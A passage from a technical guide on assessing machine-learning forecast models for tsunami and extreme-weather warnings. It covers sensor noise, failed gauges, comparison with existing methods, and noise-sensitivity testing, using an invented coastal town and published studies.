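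For public warnings, that second score wrongly gives more weight to false alarms than to missed events. In the invented town, a missed tsunami causes 50 times the loss of an evacuation. If the same ratio applied to heat records, the total loss over 100 records would equal that of about 2,500 warnings with HRES, 3,600 with GraphCast and 3,700 with Aurora. HRES would be the clear choice, despite its false alarms.

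A centre could also change how it uses a learned model. Biegert and colleagues found that three of the four models contained about the same amount of information on extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that most of the difference in scores came from forecasts that were systematically too high or too low. If a model's forecasts are too low but still rise and fall with the real danger, the centre can warn at a lower forecast value and catch many of the events it would otherwise miss. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis of 2020 forecasts, supports this. After correcting each model's forecasts statistically, it found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record levels. But the researchers fitted the correction to the same data they used to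 score the models, so the result shows what the models could achieve rather than the performance a centre would get in service.

The strongest reply to Zhang's team is that learned models and HRES produce different types of forecast. A learned model trained to minimise squared errors tends towards the average of all possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES computes one possible outcome, which can be extreme. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore compared ensembles from two learned models with the European physical ensemble on the heat records of 2022. They counted a record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

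| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast |
|---|---|
| Physical, uncorrected | 39–45% |
| Physical, with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext2 (learned) | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% |

The learned ensembles did much better than the uncorrected physical ensemble. But weather services usually correct their ensembles before using them, and after a simple correction the physical ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ones. The learned ensembles still gave better probabilities for a record, though by a smaller margin. Three days ahead, their probabilities improved on the uncorrected ensemble's by 24 and 21 per cent, while the corrected ensemble's improved by 14 per cent.

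The ranking also depended on which data the testers treated as correct. Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so Wessel and colleagues used two reconstructions of the weather. One contained 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned ensembles were clearly better when tested against the first, but the results against the second were mixed. When tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, missing 50 to 52 per cent of station records, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the uncorrected physical ensemble. These rates are high partly because a grid cell averages over local differences. Even so, the better of two models may fall far short of a requirement like the invented town's 1 per cent.

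The reply weakens the claim that physical models are generally better at extremes, but it covers only one year and one variable, temperature, which changes smoothly from place to place. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, and they do not rule out that learned models extrapolate badly. Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models, according to Physics World. An assessor cannot yet assume that either kind of model is better at unprecedented events, and has to ask for a comparison on the relevant hazard and coast.

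### Comparing the model with the method in use

A centre that rejects a learned model keeps its present method, which also misses events. The developer should therefore run both methods on the same test events, with the same sensor data and at the same number of minutes after the earthquake. In Japan, the developer would compare the model with the database of precomputed scenarios. The test events must be absent from both the model's training data and the database, because a database that already contains the test scenario will return a perfect match.

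The comparison should include the present method as the centre actually uses it, with its usual corrections and the judgement of the duty staff. For heat records, for example, most of the learned models' advantage in missed records disappeared once the physical ensemble was statistically corrected. Both methods should also work at a similar false alarm rate, because otherwise a developer could reduce the model's misses simply by making it warn more often.

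Suppose that the invented town's model does not achieve a clean result on the 480 simulated tsunamis but misses four of them, while the present method misses twelve:

| | Model warns | Model misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Present method warns** | 466 | 2 |
| **Present method misses** | 10 | 2 |

The two methods agree on 468 of the 480 events, so only the other twelve help to decide which is better. The model was right on ten of these and the present method on two. If the methods were equally good and the events independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so the model is probably better. But the model missed four of the 480 events, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 1.9 per cent, so the tests do not show that it meets the required 1 per cent. The town would then have to decide whether to accept the model anyway, and it should record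 that decision openly instead of changing the requirement afterwards.

The assessor should also look at the individual events. If the two tsunamis that only the model missed both came from outer-rise faults, the centre could keep the present method for tsunamis from such faults and use the model for the rest. It could also issue a warning whenever either method indicates one, which would leave only two misses but include the false alarms of both methods. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* includes an example of a closer combination, in which a regional physical model took the surrounding weather from the learned model Pangu-Weather. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, this combination gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the regional model took the surrounding weather from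 a global physical model. Such a combination is a new method, so it needs its own test.

The two tsunamis that both methods missed need the closest examination. If the database and the model's training set came from the same simulator, both methods may have missed them because of a shared error, and the current method would then be useless as a fallback in those events.

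## Describing the errors in the input data

In the invented town's 480 simulated tsunamis, every seabed gauge reading exactly matches the simulated water level, whereas readings from real gauges always contain some error. Input noise is any difference between a sensor's output and the physical quantity it should measure, so it includes missing readings as well as inaccurate ones. A developer's claim that a model "tolerates noise" cannot be tested until the developer specifies which errors occur, how large they are and how often they happen.

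### Instrument noise and drift

A seabed gauge measures the pressure of the water above it. One hectopascal (hPa) corresponds to about one centimetre of water, so software can convert a change in pressure into a wave height.

Modern gauges are very precise over the minutes that a tsunami wave takes to pass. *Coastal tsunami prediction in Tohoku region, Japan, based on S-net observations* (Wang, Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports that S-net, a network of 150 seabed stations along the Japan Trench, can detect tsunamis of less than a centimetre. *Temperature correction and usefulness of ocean bottom pressure data* (2011) examined six older cabled gauges and found that rapid temperature changes produced false signals of only millimetres at the time scale of a tsunami. The effect was much stronger over hours and days, and it grew from year to year. A noise figure from the year of installation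 may therefore be too low a decade later.

Readings from most of the six gauges also drifted upwards by no more than a few hectopascals (hPa) a year, while those from one gauge fell by about 100 hPa a year. Even the larger drift is only about 0.01 hPa an hour, so it does not harm a tsunami forecast if the software measures each change from the pressure just before the earthquake.

### Shaking in the first minutes

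Close to the earthquake, the simple conversion from pressure to wave height fails. When the seabed accelerates upwards, it pushes against the whole column of water above it, and the gauge records the extra pressure. Mizutani, Yomogida and Tanioka (2020), in *Early tsunami detection with near-fault ocean-bottom pressure gauge records*, give this pressure as the density of the water times its depth h times the acceleration a. Dividing by the pressure of one metre of water gives the false wave height:

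**false wave height = h × a/g**

At a depth of 2,000 metres, a seafloor acceleration of 1 per cent of g, the acceleration due to gravity, changes the measured pressure by as much as 20 metres of water would. This false signal rises and falls with the ground, typically every 7 to 20 seconds, so averaging over a longer period removes most of it, but only once the shaking has ended. After the magnitude 8.3 Tokachi-oki earthquake of 2003, signals unrelated to the tsunami disturbed the pressure record for nearly five minutes.

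Developers usually discard this part of the record. In *Machine learning-based tsunami inundation prediction derived from offshore observations*, Mulia, Ueda and colleagues (2022) leave out the first three minutes of S-net data. Leaving out three minutes would not have been enough in 2003. Wang and colleagues leave out five, which reduces lead time by two more minutes. Mizutani and colleagues propose a filter that separates the tsunami from the shaking about 30 seconds after the earthquake starts. They tested it on one magnitude 6.0 earthquake, whose tsunami was under 2 centimetres high, and on a single record from 2003. A warning centre would need results from more large earthquakes before relying on it.

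### Real and false steps

A seabed gauge moves with the seabed. If an earthquake lifts both the seabed and the sea surface by 2 metres, the depth of the water stays the same, so the gauge records no change even though there is a 2-metre wave above it. Once the wave has moved away, the gauge records a lasting fall of 2 metres. Developers can calculate this effect and include it in the training data, as Wang's and Mulia's teams both do. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (Oishi, Furumura and Imamura, 2026) also includes it in the training data for its model, GenTEW.

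Seabed pressure gauges can record false steps in pressure that a simulator of the seabed and the sea does not produce. After the earthquake off Fukushima in November 2016, an S-net station about 60 kilometres from the epicentre recorded a sudden pressure rise of about 30 hPa, equivalent to 30 centimetres of water. The seabed could hardly have moved that much so far away, according to *Tsunami analysis using the S-net pressure gauge records*. The shaking had rotated the station by almost six degrees. The false step was nearly as large as the tsunami signals, which reached at most 40 centimetres on the network.

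Each S-net station has a backup pressure sensor, and at this station the backup's reading jumped by about 37 hPa. At stations where the readings jumped but the station hardly rotated, the two sensors agreed well. Agreement between them therefore does not show that a jump is real, probably because their shared housing contributes to the error.

Strong shaking can leave a small constant error in the output of a seismic accelerometer. Software that calculates ground movement integrates the acceleration twice, so an error of 0.001 metres per second squared becomes a false movement of 1.8 metres after one minute.

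Buoys that track their height by satellite depend on a reference station on land. If the coast sinks by half a metre, the sea appears to rise by half a metre. For the 2011 tsunami, Oishi and colleagues corrected the buoy records using the land shift observed at the time, assuming it grew evenly over five minutes. In a new event, the warning centre would have to estimate the shift as it happened, using satellite positions measured at other stations on land.

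*Metrics for Evaluating GNSS Real-Time High(er)-Rate Performance* puts the precision of real-time GNSS positions at the centimetre level, with at least one position a second and a delay of less than a second. *Noise Characteristics of Operational Real-Time High-Rate GNSS Positions* (Melgar, Crowell and colleagues, 2020) examines one year of data from 213 sites between California and Alaska. The team judged the quality more than sufficient for monitoring large earthquakes, although outliers still occurred too often. The study also provides noise models that developers can use to generate realistic artificial errors.

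### Tides and weather

The tide is often larger than the tsunami at a seabed gauge. A tide that rises and falls by 1 metre around the average level can change the reading by about 17 centimetres in 20 minutes. Software therefore predicts the tide and subtracts it from the reading. *A survey on tidal analysis and forecasting methods for Tsunami detection* (2014) explains that more accurate predictions let a warning centre set a lower detection threshold and so detect smaller tsunamis.

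An assessor should check that the developer removed the tide with a method that works during an event. Researchers who study an old tsunami can filter the complete record, including hours of data from after the wave. Wang and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to the tide, which a centre can easily do in real time.

Weather can also raise waves that look like small tsunamis. On 1 July 2020, S-net recorded waves of about 2 centimetres although no earthquake had occurred. *Meteotsunami observed by the deep-ocean seafloor pressure gauge network off northeastern Japan* traces them to a fast-moving area of low air pressure. These readings are not input noise, because the waves were real. The developer should still list such waves among the events that the model may encounter, because they reach many gauges and could look like a consistent signal from an earthquake.

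### Wrong times, missing data and lost cables

A clock error assigns a correct reading to the wrong time. On the steepest part of a wave that peaks 1 metre above normal sea level, with 20 minutes between crests, a ten-second error changes the reading by about 5 centimetres. The effect on the output depends on the model. The model of Mulia and colleagues uses only the highest water level at each station, so a small clock error hardly affects it, but a false upward step in the readings can add its full height to the input.

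Gaps in the data are dangerous when the software fills them with values that could be real readings. In their experiments with failed stations, Mulia and colleagues set the missing values to zero, which is also what a working gauge reads when there is no tsunami above it. A model that receives a zero cannot distinguish a broken gauge from a calm sea unless a separate input marks the gauge as missing.

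A stuck gauge, which keeps sending its last value, has the same effect but is harder to notice because data continue to arrive. Real readings always vary slightly, so the software can reject a gauge that sends exactly the same value for a minute. How often gauges get stuck, drop out or lose the correct time depends on the network's equipment, so the centre should take these rates from the network operator's logs.

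A cable fault cuts off many gauges at once. S-net has six cable segments, and Mulia and colleagues note that all the stations on one or more segments could fail together. In the invented town, one fault would cut off ten of the twenty gauges, all in the same part of the sea.

### Why the size of an error is not enough

Suppose a developer states only that the gauge noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 metres. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, about two thirds of the readings are within 0.03 metres of the correct value. But a gauge that is perfect in 99 of 100 earthquakes and jumps by 0.3 metres in the other one has the same standard deviation. That jump can cause a missed warning, whereas the normally distributed errors are a minor nuisance in every event. The specification therefore has to state how often each size of error occurs.

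The time scale matters because averaging reduces errors that change quickly. If the error changes independently every second, the average of 60 readings has an error of only about 0.4 centimetres. Averaging more readings does not reduce a drift or a step in this way.

Errors also cancel out between gauges, but only if they are independent. Let σ be the standard deviation at each of n gauges and r the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical errors). The standard deviation of their average is then:

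**σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r)/n)**

For the invented town's twenty gauges, with σ at 0.03 metres, this gives 0.007 metres if the errors are independent, 0.022 if r is 0.5, and 0.03 if they are identical. An error that all the gauges share, such as a badly predicted tide, is no smaller with twenty gauges than with one.

Finally, the developer has to find out whether the noise gets worse during the event, because noise measured on quiet days is only a lower limit for the noise in a severe event. Pressure sensors of the type used in S-net normally drift by about 9 hPa a year, but after the 2016 earthquake some stations drifted by a few hectopascals an hour, thousands of times faster. In 2011 the shaking drove sensitive seabed seismometers off Miyagi beyond their range and rotated accelerometers outside the main rupture area, according to Kubota et al. (2021). River gauges can fail in a similar way.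 They usually measure the water level, which hydrologists convert into flow using earlier measurements at the same place. If a flood scours the riverbed, the same level corresponds to a different flow.

### The noise equation in GenTEW

GenTEW forecasts flooding in Sendai from up to 150 offshore records. It produces an ensemble of 51 forecasts, and for each one the software adds different artificial noise to the input:

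**W′ = W + γ_mult × |W| × δ_long + γ_add × δ_short**

W is the original record of the water level at each sensor, and W′ is the altered record that the model receives. The other terms describe two kinds of noise.

The middle term changes slowly and is proportional to the signal. |W| is the size of the wave at that moment, ignoring its sign, so the term is zero where the sea is calm. δ_long is a smooth random curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The software draws a separate curve for each sensor and smooths it over a period of between one minute and one hour. γ_mult sets the strength of the noise. For each forecast, the software picks this strength at random between zero and an upper limit, α, and uses the same strength and smoothing period for all sensors.

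The last term varies quickly and does not depend on the wave. δ_short is another random curve, smoothed over at most one minute. γ_add sets its standard deviation, which the software also picks at random, up to 0.1 metres.

Suppose a gauge records 0.50 metres. If γ_mult is 0.3 and δ_long is −1 at that moment, the slow noise removes 0.15 metres. If γ_add is 0.03 metres and δ_short is 0.5, the fast noise adds 0.015 metres. The model then receives a value of 0.365 metres.

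Only the fast term represents measurement error. Oishi and colleagues introduced the slow term to represent the model's own uncertainty, and chose α to make the ensemble's spread match its actual errors. They tried values from 0 to 5 on 50 simulated tsunamis and took the smallest one that made the spread at least as large as the error. If even 5 was not enough, they used 5. With the full sensor network, they arrived at these values:

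| Minutes after the earthquake | α when forecasting flood depth | α when forecasting arrival time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

These values cannot describe the sensors. At 2.5 minutes, the same records receive the strongest possible slow noise for one forecast and none for the other. With α at 5, some altered waves are almost ten times as high as the originals. An assessor should therefore not accept a high α as evidence that the model works with bad sensors. This is still a legitimate way to adjust an ensemble, and Oishi and colleagues are open about its purpose.

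The 0.1-metre limit on the fast term has a weaker basis than its precision suggests. Oishi and colleagues cite Mulia and colleagues, who had too few tsunami records from S-net to measure the error properly and assumed values of 0.01 and 0.1 metres. Mulia and colleagues also added the error to a single number per station, the highest water level, where it cannot average out, whereas in GenTEW it fluctuates within about a minute and largely cancels out over a longer record.

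A limit of 0.1 metres easily covers instrument noise, but not the permanent false step of 0.3 metres from 2016. The equation also has no terms for shaking, clock errors or lost gauges. Shaking could affect the first GenTEW forecast, which uses data from only 2.5 minutes after the earthquake. A developer who uses the equation still has to specify all these errors separately.

### The invented town's specification

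The developer can now write the part of the declared input range that concerns the sensors. For each error, the developer decides whether the model has to work despite it or whether the centre should reject the forecast and use the fallback. The developer can exclude an error from the range only if the centre can detect it during the event. If the developer simply wrote "no false steps", the centre could not tell when a step had made the forecast invalid. The model therefore has to pass its tests with any errors that nobody can detect in time.

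A strong local earthquake can cause drift, false steps and a broken cable at the same time. The invented town's range therefore includes any combination of the errors marked "inside".

An error placed outside the range still counts towards the reliability requirement. The town has about a 5 per cent chance of losing both cables, which is more than the 1 per cent it allows for its sensors. It therefore needs a fallback that works without the gauges, or a second cable on a safer route.

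In the table, "local" means a dangerous tsunami from a nearby earthquake. The figures marked "assumed" are invented, and a real centre would have to replace them with measurements before approving the model.

| Error | Size and duration | Correlation | Frequency | Source of the figure | Declared input range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge noise | Standard deviation of 0.03 m, changing every second | Independent between gauges | Always | Assumed; measure on the town's own gauges | Inside |
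| Fast drift | Up to 0.03 m an hour | Independent between gauges | Some gauges in every local event | *Tsunami analysis using the S-net pressure gauge records* for the size; frequency assumed | Inside |
| Shaking | Many metres, for up to 5 minutes | All gauges near the earthquake | Every local event | Mizutani and colleagues | Outside; software discards the first 5 minutes |
| Seabed movement | Up to 2 m, permanent | Neighbouring gauges move together | Every local event | Assumed; take from the scenario set | Inside |
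| False step | 0.3 m, permanent | Both sensors in a housing; up to two gauges | 1 in 5 local events | *Tsunami analysis using the S-net pressure gauge records* for the size; the rest assumed | Inside |
| Tide left in the signal | 0.02 m over 20 minutes | Same at all gauges | Always | Calculated for a 1 m tide, 90 per cent removed | Inside |
| Clock error | Up to 10 seconds | All gauges on one cable | 1 in 100 events | Assumed; check the operator's logs | Inside; larger errors outside |
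| Gap in the data | Up to 1 minute | Often all gauges on one cable | 1 in 20 events | Assumed; check the operator's logs | Inside; after 1 minute, the gauge counts as lost |
| Stuck value | Same reading for over 1 minute | Single gauge | 1 in 100 events | Assumed; check the operator's logs | Outside; software marks the gauge as lost |
| Lost gauges | Up to three, for the whole event | Independent | 1 in 10 events | Assumed; check the operator's logs | Inside |
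| One cable lost | Ten gauges, for the whole event | All gauges on the cable | About 1 in 10 dangerous tsunamis | Calculated from the assumed 10 per cent failure rate per cable | Inside |
| Both cables lost | All twenty gauges | Complete | About 1 in 20 dangerous tsunamis | Calculated; assumes half of each cable's failures are shared | Outside; the fallback takes over |

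## Testing the response to noise and missing sensors

The invented town's specification lists the sensor errors that its model must tolerate. To test this, the developer adds these errors to the test data and compares the resulting forecasts with those from clean data. The comparison measures the model's noise sensitivity, which is how much the forecast and the warning decision based on it change when the input changes by a stated amount.

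### The clean baseline

The developer first runs the finished model on the 480 simulated dangerous tsunamis with exact readings and saves every forecast. After that, the model, the scenarios, the amount of data and the 1-metre threshold must stay the same. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a new miss comes from the noise or from another change. The test also needs harmless tsunamis, because noise can push a forecast of 0.9 metres above the threshold and cause a false alarm.

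For each noisy forecast, the developer records how much the predicted depth changed and whether the warning decision changed, because the average change in depth does not show how many warnings the noise prevented. The developer should also report the deepest tsunami the model missed, since missing a 3-metre flood is far worse than missing a 1.03-metre one.

### Adding the errors

The developer tests the model with each error alone, at its specified size, and then with all the errors together. The single tests show which error to fix. The combined test is more realistic, because a local earthquake can cause several errors at once. For example, if one error lowers the forecast for a 1.2-metre tsunami by 0.10 metres and another lowers it by 0.15 metres, neither causes a miss alone, but together they do. Doubling each error is also useful, because many of the specified sizes are assumptions.

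A single random draw of the noise may be harmless by chance, so the developer repeats each test many times. If noise causes a miss in 1 per cent of draws for a given tsunami, 1,000 draws will usually measure that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. For 480 tsunamis, this requires 480,000 forecasts for each error tested, which takes less than seven hours at a twentieth of a second per forecast. More draws do not increase the number of tsunamis tested, which remains 480.

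The noise also needs a realistic pattern in time. Researchers have traditionally assumed that background noise in the open ocean is normally distributed, and that its power grows with the square of the period for periods between 10 minutes and two hours. Santellanes and Melgar (2025) point out that this description comes from temporary sensors, deployed for several weeks to 11 months in scattered parts of the Pacific. They measured the noise at 34 stations of DART, a network of deep-sea tsunami gauges, using one to 15 years of records. Even under the traditional rule, noise with a period of an hour has 36 times the power of noise with a period of 10 minutes. A program that draws a new random value every second therefore leaves out most of the noise that could be mistaken for a tsunami. A simple solution is to take stretches of noise from the town's records of quiet days and add them to the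 simulated waves, although this leaves out the errors that an earthquake causes.

### Removing gauges

The invented town's model must work with up to three of its twenty gauges missing. There are 1,350 ways to remove one, two or three gauges, so the developer can test all of them on all 480 tsunamis in about nine hours. Removing gauges one at a time is not enough, because if two neighbouring gauges record almost the same wave, the model can work without one of them but perhaps not without both.

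Large networks have too many combinations of failed stations to test them all. With 150 stations, there are more than a million billion combinations of ten failures, and 100 random selections have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one of the worst thousandth. Random selection also rarely reproduces a cable failure. If the invented town's developer removed ten gauges at random, all ten would be on the same cable only about once in 92,000 selections, although the town expects to lose a whole cable in about one of every ten dangerous tsunamis. The developer therefore has to test the loss of each cable deliberately. A search for the most harmful inputs is a separate test.

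During these tests, the software must treat missing gauges exactly as it will in operation. If the operational system marks a gauge as missing but the test sets its reading to zero, the test does not measure how the operational system responds to a missing gauge.

### Failed stations on the Sanriku coast

Mulia and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on their neural network, which forecasts flood depths at 214,356 points in seven places on the southern Sanriku coast of Japan. Its input is the highest water level at each of the 150 S-net stations. The team trained it on 3,093 simulated tsunamis and tested it on 480 others. With 20 minutes of data and every station working, it was 98 per cent accurate.

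The team then made 10 stations fail at random, then 20, and so on up to 140, with 100 random selections at each step. Ten failures usually reduced the accuracy only slightly, but in one selection it fell to 70.7 per cent with 140 stations still working. One selection with 140 failures, which left only ten stations working, still reached 84.8 per cent. Which stations fail can therefore matter more than how many, and an average over the 100 selections would not have shown this.

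The first version of the paper tested only random failures. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that an earthquake was quite likely to cut a cable and disable a whole segment. Mulia and colleagues then removed each of the six segments in turn. Accuracy fell to 66 per cent without segment three but stayed at 84 per cent or more when any other segment was removed. According to Wang and colleagues, segment three lies off Miyagi and Iwate, the prefectures that contain the seven places. This dependence on one segment is the paper's most important finding for an assessor.

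"Accuracy" has an unusual meaning here. At every point where the true depth was at least 0.2 metres, Mulia and colleagues divided the true depth by the forecast depth. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios, K, over all points and all 480 tsunamis:

**accuracy = K or 1/K, whichever is smaller, as a percentage**

Forecasts that are too high cancel out forecasts that are too low. If a model forecast twice the true depth at half of the points and half the true depth at the others, K would be 1 and the accuracy 100 per cent. The 98 per cent accuracy therefore means that the forecasts had almost no overall bias, not that they were within 2 per cent of the true depth.

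Mulia and colleagues also report that the ratios spread by a factor of 1.47. If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed, about two thirds of the ratios are within that factor of the mean. About a quarter of the forecasts would then be below 1 metre at places where the water reaches 1.3 metres, even with all stations working. The share could be higher, because the network fits small tsunamis less well than large ones.

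The measure also does not show the direction of the error. A value of 70.7 per cent could mean that forecasts are typically 29 per cent too low, which leads to missed warnings, or 41 per cent too high, which leads to false alarms. Underestimates seem more likely because the failed stations sent zeros, but a network can err in either direction when its inputs are unlike any in its training data.

This measure is still better than the one it replaced. The first version used the root mean square error over all points, and another reviewer objected that anyone could shrink that error at will by adding inland points that never flood. Counting missed warnings, as the invented town does, avoids both problems. The town should also repeat the failure tests with less data. Mulia and colleagues ran theirs only with 20 minutes of data, and with ten minutes the accuracy was already lower, at 92.6 per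 cent, even without noise or missing sensors.

The team tested the response to noise only on the 2011 tsunami. They added random errors to the water level at each station and made 100 forecasts. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 metres, the standard deviation of the forecast depth was up to 0.2 metres, and it rose to as much as 1.5 metres when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. An error of a few centimetres offshore can therefore become a large one on land. However, some of the most sensitive places were under as much as 20 metres of water, where an error of 1.5 metres would not change the decision to evacuate.

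### Noise in the 2011 buoy records

Makinoshima and colleagues measured how much their network depended on each of its 49 offshore and five onshore observation points. They set the data from one point at a time to zero, ran the 1,000 test tsunamis again and calculated the relative increase in the average squared error. The forecast for Sendai depended mainly on points above the areas of large fault movement and along the tsunami's path to the coast. Distant points had almost no effect. A centre can use these results to decide which instruments to repair first, but cannot use them to tell what happens when several neighbouring points fail together.

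The team had far fewer instruments for the real 2011 tsunami, so they retrained the network to use data from three satellite-tracked buoys and three land stations. They filled gaps in the buoy records with smooth curves. With 20 minutes of data or less, when the buoys had recorded almost no tsunami, the network produced physically impossible waves. It forecast a depth of 3.88 metres with 35 minutes of data and 5.64 metres with 40 minutes. Debris at a nearby school showed that the water reached about 4.6 metres.

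They then added noise that the same buoys had recorded a day before the earthquake. The new flood forecast was 99.999 per cent similar to the old one. Even with artificial noise of up to 20 per cent of the highest recorded wave, the similarity averaged 99.7 per cent over 1,000 draws.

These figures are less reassuring than they look because the test used the kind of noise that a network can most easily average out. The team extracted the buoy noise by subtracting a 15-minute running average, which removes most of any slow drift or permanent step. The artificial noise was white noise, which changes independently from one reading to the next. If its values were evenly distributed, averaging one minute of readings would reduce noise of 20 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

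The 2011 tsunami was also so large that a moderate error could not have changed the decision. A noise test on a 5-metre flood therefore cannot show how often the model would miss a 1.2-metre one. The network was trained only on earthquakes with magnitudes between 9.0 and 9.2, so it had learned nothing about smaller ones. The narrow range of training data may also explain the impossible waves in the first 20 minutes, since a nearly calm sea at every buoy would have been unusual in that data.

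### Tests on real seabed records

Later work has used records from real seabed gauges, including their faults. Wang and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network designed to reconstruct clean data from damaged data, on 800 simulated tsunamis from earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 to 8.8. It uses data from 44 S-net stations to forecast the waves at four coastal tide gauges. They tested it on records of the November 2016 tsunami, which included a false downward trend at one station and a sudden step at another.

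The quality index compares the squared errors in the height of the highest wave at the four gauges with the squared heights, and a perfect forecast scores 100 per cent. Fifteen minutes after the 2016 earthquake, the index was 91.4 per cent, about the same as the 90.9 per cent for 200 simulated tsunamis. The model therefore performed reasonably well with two of its 44 stations faulty. Despite the high index, the forecast for Miyako, one of the four gauges, was still much too low at that point.

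Wang and colleagues attribute part of the error to the faulty stations, but how much is unclear because the earthquake was also of a type that the training set did not include. Comparing forecasts from a clean simulation of the same tsunami, with and without the two station faults added, would separate these causes.

The team ran a similar test after the model performed even worse on the Tonga eruption of January 2022. The quality index was 50.2 per cent with ten minutes of data but fell to −25.6 per cent with 25 minutes, and the model greatly overestimated the waves at most gauges. Changes in air pressure had disturbed the seabed records. But when the team simulated readings from a distant earthquake in Chile, without sensor noise, the forecasts were just as poor. Sensor noise alone therefore cannot explain the failure. The more likely cause is that the model was trained only on tsunamis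 that start near Japan.

Oishi and colleagues tested GenTEW with real records from 2011, before S-net existed, using only instruments 10 to 20 kilometres off the coast. The flood forecast agreed with surveys of the real flood, but the ensemble needed 30 to 40 minutes of data to settle, and the tsunami reached the Sendai coast after about 60 minutes. With fewer sensors, the forecasts became less accurate, but the spread of the ensemble grew with the error. A single forecast would not have shown this loss of accuracy. The spread matches the error partly because the team adjusts GenTEW's artificial noise to make it do so.

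### Calculating the effect of noise

For small errors, a developer can estimate the effect on the forecast without random draws. The calculation needs g, the sensitivity of the forecast depth to each gauge's reading. To measure g for one gauge, the developer raises its reading by 0.01 metres, runs the model again and divides the change in forecast depth by 0.01.

If the gauges have errors e₁ to e₂₀, the error in the forecast is approximately the sum of their effects:

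**forecast error ≈ g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g₂₀e₂₀**

The variance is the average of this error squared, assuming that the gauge errors average zero. Squaring the sum gives 400 products, one for every pair of gauges, including each gauge paired with itself. The average of eᵢ × eⱼ is the covariance of the two errors, which is zero for different gauges if their errors are independent. With all the covariances in a table Σ and all the sensitivities in a column g, the sum becomes:

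**variance of the forecast ≈ gᵀΣg**

The small T means the column is turned on its side, so the multiplication gives a single number. The square root of that number is the standard deviation, or spread, of the forecast.

Suppose the invented town's model takes one reading from each of 20 gauges. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 metres, and every sensitivity is 0.25. If the errors are independent, only the 20 products of a gauge with itself contribute to the output's variance, which is 20 × 0.25² × 0.03², giving a standard deviation of 0.034 metres. If all the gauges share the same error, all 400 products contribute, and the standard deviation is 0.15 metres.

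Now let a tsunami reach a true depth of 1.3 metres, which the model forecasts correctly from clean data. Noise causes a miss if it lowers the forecast by more than 0.3 metres. For normally distributed errors, the chances are:

| Correlation between gauges | Spread of the forecast | Chance of missing the 1.3-metre tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.034 m | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.11 m | 0.3% |
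| 0.73 | 0.13 m | 1% |
| 1 (identical) | 0.15 m | 2.3% |

Each gauge has the same accuracy in every row. If the developer assumes the gauges' errors are independent when they are shared, the estimated chance of a miss is almost zero, but the actual chance is more than twice the 1 per cent that the town allows.

The 1 per cent allowance strictly applies to all dangerous tsunamis together, and most are either well above 1.3 metres or closer to the threshold. Suppose again that one in ten reaches between 1 and 1.25 metres, and that their depths are evenly spread over that range and a little beyond it. Independent noise would then cause the model to miss about 0.5 per cent of all dangerous tsunamis, and identical noise about 2.4 per cent. Identical noise would still exceed the allowance, and even independent noise would use about half of it.

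### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that doubling the error doubles its effect. This was only roughly true in the noise ensemble of Mulia and colleagues, where ten times as much noise raised the largest spread from 0.2 to 1.5 metres instead of the expected 2.

One reason is that many networks, including theirs, replace negative values with zero at each step. Where the model forecasts dry land, a small change in the input may not change the forecast. The sensitivity is then zero and the formula gives no spread, even though a larger change could make the model forecast flooding. Real coasts behave similarly, because a few extra centimetres of water make little difference on land until the wave tops the seawall.

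Random noise also makes the model's input too high on average if the model uses only the highest reading from each gauge, because the highest of many noisy readings tends to be one that the noise has raised. With an independent error of 0.03 metres every second, the highest of 900 readings of a calm sea will be about 0.1 metres too high. If this happened at all twenty gauges, the invented town's forecast would be about 0.5 metres too high. To avoid this, the developer can average the readings over each minute before choosing the highest average.

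Losing gauges often changes the input too much for the formula to apply. Suppose the invented town's forecast of 1.3 metres is a quarter of the sum of all the readings, and the average reading is 0.26 metres. If three average gauges fail and the software sets them to zero, the forecast falls to about 1.1 metres and the town still evacuates. If the three gauges with the highest readings fail instead, and each should have read 0.5 metres, the forecast falls to about 0.9 metres and the town does not evacuate. A real network may react more or less strongly than this sum, so only a test with the gauges removed can show how much its forecast changes.

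The sensitivities also differ from one tsunami to the next, so the developer has to measure them for each test event. The formula is most useful for finding the gauges and shared errors that matter most. Where its results disagree with those of the random draws, the assessor should rely on the draws.

### When a model responds too little

A model that barely responds to its input could pass every noise test, but it would also barely respond to a larger tsunami. The model's response should therefore match that of the real sea or, if that is unknown, that of the simulator.

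To test this, the developer runs a scenario twice, the second time with 10 per cent more movement on the fault. Suppose the simulated depth in the town rises from 1.30 to 1.50 metres but the model's forecast rises only from 1.30 to 1.35 metres, a quarter of the correct increase. The model would probably do extremely well in a noise test, but it would underestimate most tsunamis that are larger than usual.

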